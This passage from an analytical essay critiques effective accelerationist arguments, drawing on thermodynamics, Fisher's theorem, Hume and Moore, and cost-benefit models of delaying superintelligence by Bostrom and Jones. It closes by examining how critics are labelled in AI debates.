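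One of his examples is a gas in a cylinder whose walls stay at a constant temperature. A piston moves in at a steady speed and compresses the gas. In a second experiment the gas starts out compressed and the piston moves out at the same speed, so the second experiment is the first one in reverse. The molecules strike the piston differently each time, so the entropy produced varies from run to run. Crooks proved that

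P(+ΔS) / P(−ΔS) = exp(ΔS/k)

where P(+ΔS) is the chance that a forward run produces an amount of entropy ΔS, P(−ΔS) is the chance that a reverse run destroys the same amount, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10k, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. In everyday terms 10k is a minute amount. When one joule of heat leaves a cup of coffee at 77 °C for a room at 27 °C, entropy rises by about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ k, which is why nobody has ever seen a cup of coffee reheat itself.

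This exponential is the source of Verdon and bayeslord's claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. But Crooks compared a process with its own reverse. Verdon and bayeslord need to compare two different processes, one with the smarter civilisation and one without it, and the theorem doesn't give the odds of one over the other. A wooden table in a room with oxygen, for example, would produce far more entropy by burning than by staying intact, yet it may last three hundred years because nothing has set it alight.

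### The minimum cost of making a copy

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied similar reasoning to things that copy themselves. Suppose one bacterium in a flask of broth becomes two. In principle one of the two could turn back into broth. The less likely this is, the more entropy the original division must have produced. England published a simple formula for this in 2013, which Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, restates as

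ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ)

where ΔS is the entropy produced in making one copy, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which it turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. If g is a million times δ, each copy must produce at least 13.8k. A cell produces more than that, about 20k, by breaking down a single molecule of its chemical fuel, ATP.

The formula gives the minimum heat a self-copying system must release. It doesn't imply that releasing more heat makes the system more successful, as one of England's own examples shows. He considered an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole each time it copies itself, and the reaction supplies about 10, so it can grow at that rate. DNA would last some 30 million years, and this durability raises the minimum to 16. The same reaction can't supply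 that much, so a DNA version could not grow that fast. Having to dissipate more would be an advantage if dissipation led to success, but in this example it prevents the molecule from growing at the required rate.

England also calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum possible heat when it divides, and he admired it for being so close to the limit. A defender of the notes could point instead to Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, who rederived England's relation by another route and took its physical basis seriously. One consequence Ruelle lists is that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. That is correct, but a replicator may also dissipate more heat simply because it is inefficient.

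Kolchinsky doubts that the formula limits the growth of real organisms at all. He accepts England's general method, but objects that δ is the rate of copying in reverse. He proves that no replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at a fixed rate per individual. In a population of n, the minimum entropy per copy would be

k ln(g/δ) + k ln n

which grows without limit as the population does, although making a copy produces only a finite amount. Real organisms die by breaking down into waste, and this has its own chemistry, so its speed says little about the cost of copying. Kolchinsky put the ordinary death rate of *E. coli* into the formula anyway, about one in 2,000 per generation, and got a minimum of 7.6k. England's estimate of what the bacterium really produces is 3.3 × 10¹¹ k, more than 40 billion times as much. A limit so far below what bacteria do can't tell us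 which of them will thrive.

### Dissipative adaptation

England's later work comes closer to what Verdon and bayeslord need. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), a paper from his group, drops the assumption that anything copies itself and examines how matter might come to look adapted to a source of energy.

Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, explains dissipative adaptation, the mechanism that the notes cite. When an outside force keeps shaking matter, the matter keeps rearranging at random. Some arrangements absorb more energy from the shaking, which can push the matter over a barrier into a new arrangement. The matter then loses that energy as heat, so it can't use it to cross back. Over time, the matter collects in arrangements that it reached by absorbing energy well, and it can look as if someone had designed it for that force.

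Simulations give the idea some support. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of chemicals with randomly chosen reactions, which could draw strongly on an energy source only at rare combinations of concentrations. The mixtures reached these combinations more often than expected by chance. But Marsh also quotes England's group on a case in which matter absorbed a great deal of energy as it changed, then ended up in states "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors". Similarly, a wine glass shatters when a singer hits its resonant note because it absorbs the sound so well, but the shards hardly absorb it at all.

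Marsh reports an anonymous referee's objection that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. England's equation for comparing two end states also includes how much energy each state contains and how easily matter can get back out of it, and these may matter more than the energy absorbed on the way. *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture "very elegant" but leaves open whether real living systems behave that way.

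Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested the idea that more dissipation is better for life. They modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is powered by ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre, dissipation kept rising, but the protein's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell. They also modelled a chemical clock, like those that maintain the body's daily rhythm, and found that it was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. They conclude that there is no general link between how much a living process dissipates and how well it works.

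Physics may even push some structures to use energy efficiently rather than to use as much as possible. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) argues that when some structures run on energy that others have already partly used, only efficient ones can last. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction* describes a similar pressure in simulated chemical networks and suggests that it may have helped early biochemistry develop. The 2020 paper still holds that the second law favours having such structures over having none. So physics may well help to explain why organised matter arises where energy flows, but that falls far short of showing that it favours the structures that use the most energy.

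Dissipation also has little to do with intelligence. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses. Weight for weight, which may be the fairer comparison, people give off far more heat than the Sun, but on England's figures a fast-growing *E. coli* gives off hundreds of times as much as a person sitting in a chair.

Physics also can't determine which uses of energy are useful, and England was careful about a similar point in his 2012 paper. To a physicist, a bacterium is atoms like any others, so England imagined asking a microbiologist to count the healthy bacteria in each possible arrangement of the atoms. The equations apply once somebody has chosen what to count, whether that is healthy bacteria or tumours. No term in Crooks's or England's equations stands for consciousness, so they don't support the notes' claim that unconscious superintelligence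 would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" and is therefore nothing to worry about.

### Fisher's theorem and the market

Under Fisher's theorem, selection raises average fitness faster when the variance in fitness is greater. Verdon and bayeslord use the theorem to argue that regulation does harm by suppressing variety. If half of a population has a fitness of 1.0 and the other half 1.2, the mean is 1.1. Each half is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01. The fitter half produces 54.5 per cent of the next generation, which raises the mean by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009.

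But the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from selection. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, illustrates this with a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours. Selection favours them, which raises average fitness, but everyone then has more selfish neighbours, which can lower it by more. To put numbers on his example, suppose that selfish individuals have a fitness of 1.2 and the rest 1.0, and that each extra percentage point of selfish individuals lowers everyone's fitness by 0.01. In one generation the selfish share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. Selection adds 0.009 to average fitness and the extra selfish neighbours subtract 0.045, so the average falls from 1.1 to about 1.06 even though the theorem holds.

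In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. One equals the variance in fitness. The other comes from changes in each type's fitness as the population around it changes, and it disappears only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. He concludes that variance does cause change, though it may not cause "progress".

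Economists applied Fisher's idea to markets long before e/acc did. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, used it to describe how competition changes a population of firms, so the analogy in the notes is respectable, but it doesn't support the conclusion they draw from it. Metcalfe (2002), in *On the Optimality of the Competitive Process*, shows that when firms differ in more than one trait that affects competition, the market does not in general select the most efficient firm, and average efficiency does not always rise. A company with a mediocre product and a brilliant sales force may outgrow one with a better product. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found that market selection does favour firms that maximise profit, but that in the long run such markets still do not behave like the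 equilibrium models that assume every firm maximises profit.

Profit is also a poor guide when a firm can push its costs onto other people. A paper mill that dumps its waste in the river can undercut one that treats it, so without rules the dirty mill grows, and everyone downstream is in the position of Gardner's selfish population. A ban on dumping changes which mills are fit. Mills still vary and compete, but selection now favours those that treat waste most cheaply. Fisher's theorem holds with or without the ban, so it is no argument for or against deregulation.

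### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all these objections failed and physicists discovered a law by which matter everywhere tends to become more intelligent, people would still have to decide whether to help.

David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from what is the case to what people ought to do without explaining the step. A conclusion about what people ought to do can't follow from premises that are only about what is the case, so an argument that goes from thermodynamics to a duty must also contain a value, such as "it is good for there to be more intelligence, of any kind." Once someone states that value, other people can ask whether they share it.

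In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore added a test for people who say that good simply *means* some natural property, such as being more evolved. The test is to ask whether something with that property is good. If the word meant the same as the property, the question would be silly, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But "this civilisation uses more energy, but is it better?" is a sensible question. Moore's test is weaker than Hume's point, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. An accelerationist might claim that goodness will likewise turn out to be persistence or captured energy. But chemists could show that H₂O explained how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt, while nobody has shown that captured energy explains why cruelty is wrong.

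Moore's main target among evolutionary thinkers was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer thought that everything from nebulae to societies develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied, and he called more evolved conduct good. He opposed most state help for the poor because he thought it interfered with this process, though he approved of private charity. His answer to Moore's question was that more evolved conduct brings more pleasure. But in that case pleasure makes the conduct good, and evolution is only the way to get it. Verdon can't give this answer, because he rejects pleasure as a measure.

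Spencer had trouble with thermodynamics too. He expected the universe to settle into a perfect balance, which he took to be its highest state. In 1858 the physicist John Tyndall pointed out that a universe in balance would be dead, and Spencer admitted that this had "staggered" him. Under the second law, an isolated system tends only towards equilibrium, in which no free energy is left to run a mind of any kind. Anyone who took that end state as a goal would be working towards the end of all minds.

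The biologist Thomas Huxley replied to evolutionary ethics of Spencer's kind in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He had defended Darwin for more than thirty years and accepted that people had evolved. But he pointed out that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does, so we cannot decide which impulses to act on from the fact that evolution produced them. He thought the moral progress of society depended on combating what he called the cosmic process. Treating an infection is one way of combating it.

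Critics complained that Huxley was setting people against nature as though they were not part of it. He conceded that they are part of it, and compared society to a garden, where a gardener who is himself a product of nature keeps out the weeds that would otherwise grow. This concession weakens the accelerationists' case more than Huxley's. If everything people do is part of the will of the universe, then so is a moratorium, and the senators who draft one carry out that will as much as engineers do.

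### Outlasting everyone else

The defenders' best answer is that they don't need a moral law. The notes predict that, given enough time, an adaptive system will outperform a static one. Groups that embrace growth will outlast those that don't, and whatever the others valued will disappear with them. So anyone who cares about anything has a reason to grow.

History offers some support. Qing China fell far behind Britain in industry and gunnery, and lost a war to it in 1842. Japan saw this, industrialised rapidly and kept its independence.

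This is a reason of prudence, of the form "if you want to last, grow". Such a reason can be very good, but only for someone who wants to last, and only if the advice is right. Growing as fast as possible is not always the way to last. Yeast in a sealed bottle of grape juice multiplies until its own alcohol kills it, while horseshoe crabs have changed little in more than a hundred million years. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) uses thermodynamics to argue against the accelerationist path, which it calls "mathematically attractive but systemically fragile". It argues that a civilisation that runs the whole planet close to the limit of the heat it can shed has no slack left for a shock unlike anything in its records. It also calls stagnation a fatal fragility. A defender may dispute the model behind this argument, but the paper shows that someone can start from the same physics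 and give the opposite advice.

The word "outlast" raises a more specific problem in the notes. They express no allegiance to biological life, so the group that lasts may be made up of machines. Telling people that they must accelerate or die is odd advice if they and their descendants die anyway and something else persists. They would have a reason to accelerate only if they cared about that something persisting, so the argument again depends on asking them to share a value.

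### If the outcome is certain, why fight for it?

Verdon calls progress inevitable but also campaigns for it, which raises the old question of why anyone should work for something that will happen anyway. Ancient philosophers knew a version of this as the *idle argument*: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. In the 1890s the German jurist Rudolf Stammler teased Marxists, who believed that socialism was bound to come, by remarking that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov gave much the same answer as Chrysippus, saying that his own efforts were a link in the chain of events that would bring socialism about.

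Someone can consistently believe that superintelligence is destined and work hard to bring it about. But a destiny that depends on people's work loses most of its appeal. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without considering anyone's efforts. If superintelligence will arrive only through people's efforts, anyone predicting it must also predict those efforts, including the efforts of people trying to stop it, which thermodynamics can't help them do.

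Other believers hold that superintelligence is certain to arrive and only the date is open. They need a reason why delay cannot last forever, and there is a fairly good one that doesn't depend on cosmology. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody breaks the restraints and builds a superintelligence. The restraints then have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting five, which makes superintelligence look inevitable.

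But if there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a war or a plague ends technological civilisation first, the chance that superintelligence ever arrives is only about two in three. Physics doesn't fix the 2 per cent annual chance that the restraints fail, and inspections and treaties might reduce it. If it halved every twenty years, the restraints would have a better than even chance of lasting for ever. Whether people could achieve that is very doubtful, for political rather than physical reasons.

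Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive and only the date is open, its proponents still have to explain why the date matters. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old and some of its stars will shine for trillions more, so a delay of fifty years is negligible on that scale. But fifty years is most of a human lifetime, and people whom superintelligence might have cured would die waiting. That is a serious reason to hurry if the cures would really come, and it doesn't depend on the universe having a will.

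Believers can instead claim that superintelligence will certainly appear somewhere, if not on Earth. We know of only one planet where anything has learned to do physics, and we would be on such a planet however rare they are, so our existence is very weak evidence about how common they are. This version of the claim also gives nobody a reason to fear critics on Earth.

A more modest version of the claim is that someone on Earth will inevitably build superintelligence. This version explains why its believers work to build it first and why they fear their critics, since critics who slowed one country but not its rivals could hand the lead to a worse government. It may be true, but it is a forecast of what Chinese companies and officials would do if American ones paused, so people who study China are better placed to judge it than physicists.

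## Is delaying AI a way of killing people?

Marc Andreessen's manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", a charge that comes from the fear that people will die waiting for superintelligence to cure them. To agree with him, a reader has to believe that delaying AI leads to deaths, that it leads to more deaths than it prevents, and that whoever delays AI has killed the people who die as a result. A reader can easily believe the first of these without believing the other two.

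### Whether waiting costs lives

Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe. If AI would prevent some of these deaths, delaying it means more people die, just as more would have died had penicillin been discovered later. Most people who want a slowdown could admit this.

How many people die because of a delay depends on what is delayed. A moratorium on training more powerful models would still let scientists look for drugs with existing models, while a ban on AI in hospitals would not. New drugs also take years to test on patients. Bostrom himself thinks that AI just short of human level would probably not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world.

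### The price of a year

The United Nations estimates that the world has about 8.2 billion people and that about 60 million of them, or 0.73 per cent, die each year. (Bostrom's daily figure comes to 62 million a year.) A year's delay would therefore lose at most 0.73 per cent of the people now alive, and only if AI would have prevented every death that year.

Let *f* be the share of deaths that AI would prevent, and let Δp be the amount by which a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction. On average the delay saves Δp × 8.2 billion lives and costs f × 60 million. These are equal when

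Δp = f × 60 million / 8.2 billion = f × 0.73 percentage points

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even | The same cut as a share of a 5% risk | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.073 points | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points | 15% | 73% |

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even if AI would abolish death, someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should accept a year's delay for safety work that removed at least about a seventh of the danger. On the same assumption, someone with the same values who puts the risk at half a per cent should reject the delay, even if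 it made AI perfectly safe.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every death counts the same, whether the person is 5 or 85. If AI gave the people it saved only ten more years each, while extinction took forty years from everybody, delay would break even at about a quarter of the figures in the table. If AI abolished ageing, everyone who died would lose roughly the same enormous amount, and the table would stand.
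- A year's delay in building AI puts back every cure by a year. The cures need not all arrive at once. If AI came to prevent half of all deaths over several decades, moving the whole schedule back by a year would eventually cost half a year's deaths.
- AI would otherwise have worked. People who die waiting lose nothing by the delay if the AI would have killed them anyway, so at a 20 per cent risk of extinction the break-even figures fall by about a fifth.
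- Waiting creates no new dangers, such as a less careful country taking the lead or a pandemic that AI could have stopped.
- Only deaths matter, and only the deaths of people alive today.

The numbers of deaths and people come from censuses and registers. Nobody has measured *f* or Δp, and there is no obvious way to do so before superintelligence exists. But the formula shows how large a benefit a proposal needs to justify a delay. Dario Amodei's legislation might impose a wait of up to 90 days between one powerful model and its successor. At most about 15 million people would die because of that wait, and it would break even if it cut the risk by 0.18 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, 0.018 percentage points would be enough.

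### An operation on everyone

Bostrom also counts only people now alive, but he measures their lives in years. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when

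(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom knows that few people would accept a coin toss between immediate death and doubling their remaining lifespan, so he also tries a formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. He bases the size of this decline on studies in health economics. On its own, this change lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent. But the formula implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 102 years. Readers who would refuse that toss have a reason to distrust the 93 per cent. The studies were also about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether their results apply to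 a life of 1,400 years.

Never building superintelligence is an extreme alternative, and most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch it. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If that fraction is a tenth, he finds that the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent. An early launch is best if safety work is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little. A fairly early launch is also best if the work is very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone.

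In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than the death rate multiplied by the chance of success, less a small correction. That is nearly the same as the break-even calculation above with *f* at 100 per cent. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, because at that constant rate people would live another 40 years on average. The real rate is 0.73 per cent, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. His model therefore makes a short delay more than three times as deadly as it would really be. With the real rate in the same formula, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk rises from eight months to nearly twelve years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate will rise as today's people age, but it would still be far longer than Bostrom's.

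People who care less about the distant future should also wait longer, because the centuries of life that AI might add count for less to them. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting the future can favour a shorter wait.

Bostrom's last group of models supports his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn much more about safety once they have a finished system to examine, so he recommends building one quickly and then pausing before wide use. He assumes very fast safety progress for the first 3.6 months, fast progress for another year, and moderate progress for five years after that. The best pauses in his results very often last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is exactly when he assumed progress would slow. The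 models show that people should pause while researchers are still learning a lot from it, but they can't show how long that will be.

He says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, push the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is least worried about a leading company using some of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up.

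The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the paper an argument for accelerationism and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards superintelligence, but he also wants a pause at the end, which effective accelerationists do not usually ask for. Haggstrom's age, 58, is relevant because Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Damon Binder (2021) uses similar reasoning in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* to reach the worrying conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity.

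### How much is wealth worth?

Jones approached the same choice through economic growth. In the model that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant risk of extinction for every year that people use it. They can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. If they run the AI for T years,

consumption = c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance of survival = e^(−δT)

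where c₀ is consumption today, g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk.

People should continue until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so people should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, and they should never start because a year of life is already worth more than that.

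At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Economists call this the *curvature* of utility and represent it by a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the acceptable total risk is about 2 per cent.

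When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, an average American is already six sevenths of the way to it, so even infinite wealth would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Poorer people have further to rise, so someone who consumes half the average should accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent, compared with about 1.7 per cent for the average person.

Jones finds an important exception if AI also makes people live longer. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does, so even cautious people can find large risks acceptable. Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk rely on the same effect. The case for taking big risks therefore rests mainly on medical benefits and much less on promises of abundance.

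Jones says that his two values for the annual risk are "completely made up", and he chose 10 per cent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The value of a life rests on better evidence, because governments use it to decide which safety measures are worth paying for. Economists have also estimated γ, but from choices involving much smaller changes than becoming 55 times richer. Small errors in the calculation can matter too. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extended Jones's model to study pauses, but Houlden then found a mistake in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

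Jones later asked how much people should pay to make AI safer if it is coming anyway. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's output per head. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even if the welfare of future generations were ignored. His main estimate is nearly 16 per cent of GDP a year. This assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, which is another guess. But the result matters to people who dislike delay, because spending may provide some of the safety that a pause would.

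### People who do not exist yet

Counting future people changes the answer enormously. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many lives humanity loses by being slow to settle space. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, compared with 10¹⁷ for a human brain. Together, these computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lived for a century, every second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives. Even counting only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

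Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although the first part of his argument, read alone, might lead someone to accelerationism. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. For people alive today, the same reduction is worth a delay of at most 1.4 years if AI would prevent every death, and about 14 years if it would prevent a tenth of them.

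Bostrom concludes that safety outranks speed, not that slower is always better. If a pause raised the chance of extinction even slightly, perhaps by handing the lead to a reckless government, the same arithmetic would favour moving faster. Guillaume Verdon could use it to defend his fear of a stagnant world government that lasts until an asteroid hits. He would have to show that this is likelier than an AI catastrophe, since the number of stars doesn't help either side estimate the odds.

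Bostrom also noted in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If those people might live long enough to enjoy the new technology, someone with this view must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of those people dying of old age first. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that view without endorsing it. One LessWrong reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The reader also thought that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they went on to live happy lives. Bostrom replied that the view may be one part of a more plausible morality, so it is worth knowing what it implies. Another reader defended the view by pointing out that people spend far more on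 living relatives than on distant descendants.

Most people probably hold a view in between. They care about humanity's survival but would not let their parents die for a tiny improvement in its chances ten million years from now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the argument from future people, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. So a critic of AI can argue for caution without appealing to future people, but only for limited caution that places a reasonable burden on people alive today.

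### Killing and failing to save

Even if delaying AI leads to more deaths than it prevents, delaying it may not be killing. Most people think it is worse to drown a man than to let him drown. Andreessen's defenders can answer that a moratorium does more than let people die, because it stops others from saving them. This is a good answer, since a person who ties up a lifeguard so that a swimmer will drown is a murderer.

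But suppose the lifeguard's boat has a fault that might blow up a crowded pier, and the harbourmaster keeps it ashore for an hour while a mechanic checks it. Swimmers may drown in that hour, and the delay may even be a bad mistake, but the harbourmaster has not murdered anyone. Drug regulators regularly make decisions like this. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of America's Food and Drug Administration refused to approve a sedative called thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Regulators have also delayed drugs that turned out to be safe, and some patients died waiting for them. We judge these decisions by whether they were reasonable given what the regulators knew.

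Nobody can name the people who would die because of a delay to AI. That makes it harder to accuse anyone of killing them, but it doesn't make the deaths less real, just as air pollution kills people even though most of its victims can't be named. The accusation has a bigger weakness, because it depends on a chain of guesses: that the AI would have worked, that it would have found the cures, and that the delay held them up.

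The same standard has to apply to developers. If their haste adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, it causes 82 million deaths on average, more than occur worldwide in a year. Anyone who calls avoidable deaths murder based on an estimate would have to call this murder too. The distinction between killing and letting die also counts against the developers, because a machine they built would do the killing. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, they would also need the patients' consent, but most of the patients have never heard of the operation. Andreessen would reply that the extra risk is nowhere near one percentage point. If he is right, haste may well save lives, but his innocence, like that of the people he accuses, then depends on an estimate of risk.

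Critics who want a long moratorium also have a large potential death toll to justify. At today's death rate, about 3 billion people will die in the next fifty years. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a fifty-year ban would result in 300 million more deaths. To break even for people alive today, the ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly four percentage points.

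## How critics are described: evidence from text analysis

People who have read the same evidence disagree in their estimates of whether delaying AI would cause more deaths than it would prevent. A writer can answer a critic's estimate with a better one, or describe the critic in a way that makes the estimate seem not worth answering. Six such descriptions are common in arguments about AI, and critics of accelerationism use all of them too.

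### Six ways to turn a critic into an obstacle

The quickest way to dismiss a critic is to use a label in place of an argument. Listeners who hear "doomer" or "decel" learn which side someone is on, and some will not need to hear more. Labels are also useful shorthand, and it is fair to call a woman a socialist if she would call herself one. One way to test a label is to replace it with the opinion it stands for. "Doomers want to restrict open-source models" becomes "people who think AI may cause a catastrophe want to restrict open-source models", which anyone can check. "Ignore her, she's a doomer" becomes "ignore her, she thinks AI may cause a catastrophe", which gives no reason to ignore her.

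Critics of the industry also label each other. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects complaints that two groups of researchers make about each other. One group studies harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, and the other fears that people will lose control of AI. Researchers who study present harms have called the fear of losing control a fetish, pseudo-religious and "criti-hype", and others have dismissed these researchers' concerns as "pet issues". UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* explains that the term "criti-hype" comes from Lee Vinsel and means criticism that feeds on the industry's hype and inflates it. This label can at least be checked, since it fits a critic who got her idea of what AI can do from a press release but not one who tested the model herself.

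A second way to describe critics is to attribute their opinions to fear or ignorance. Sutton calls his opponents frightened, and Andreessen attributes his opponents' views to bitterness. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of assuming that a man is wrong and then explaining how he became so silly. It is fair to ask why people believe something once someone has shown it to be false. If a senator thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a list, an engineer can fairly say that she doesn't know how it works, provided he explains how it does. But an explanation that would fit equally well if the critic were right doesn't show that the critic is wrong. Critics might be frightened because AI is dangerous, so their fear is no evidence that it is safe. Nor is an enthusiast's greed evidence that AI is dangerous.

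Andreessen also accuses critics of hidden motives when he calls supporters of regulation bootleggers. His opponents make the same accusation against company leaders who warn of extinction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the AI researcher Joanna Bryson called a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction "openly regulatory interference". According to Bristow and colleagues, such warnings may benefit companies by making their products sound powerful, which helps them raise money and hire people. The warnings may also lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and draw regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Even if all of this is true, superintelligence could still be dangerous.

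Some academic critics have made the charge more carefully, using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's conditions for honest argument, which require a speaker to say what is true, mean it, and respect the norms of the discussion. They doubted that AI executives who warned of extinction in 2023 meant it, because the executives were building the technology and their companies were lobbying to weaken European rules. But the critics conceded that nobody can observe a speaker's intentions, and that some people who give the warning believe it.

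A conflict of interest affects how far we should trust someone, but it doesn't make what he says false. It matters most when we have to take his word for something, as when a company reports tests that nobody else can run, and much less when he gives an argument that anyone can check. A good test is to apply the same standard to one's own side. Someone who ignores safety researchers because of their grants should also ignore investors because of their shares, which would leave few people to listen to.

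Describing caution as harm portrays people who hope to prevent deaths as people who cause them. Andreessen's charge of murder is the extreme case. Such criticism has a fair point, because delay causes harm too, and anyone who proposes a delay should admit that. Speakers should count the harm on both sides. "A year's delay would cost lives" and "every new model puts our children in danger" each count only one.

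Critics of the industry sometimes describe other critics' caution as harmful, arguing that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* calls this the Distraction Argument and reconstructs it so that readers can evaluate it. The argument depends on concern about extinction displacing concern about other harms, which researchers could check by looking at budgets and news coverage. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and creating political lock-in. That would be a good reason to examine the story closely, but it wouldn't show that the story is false, since a true story could have the same effect.

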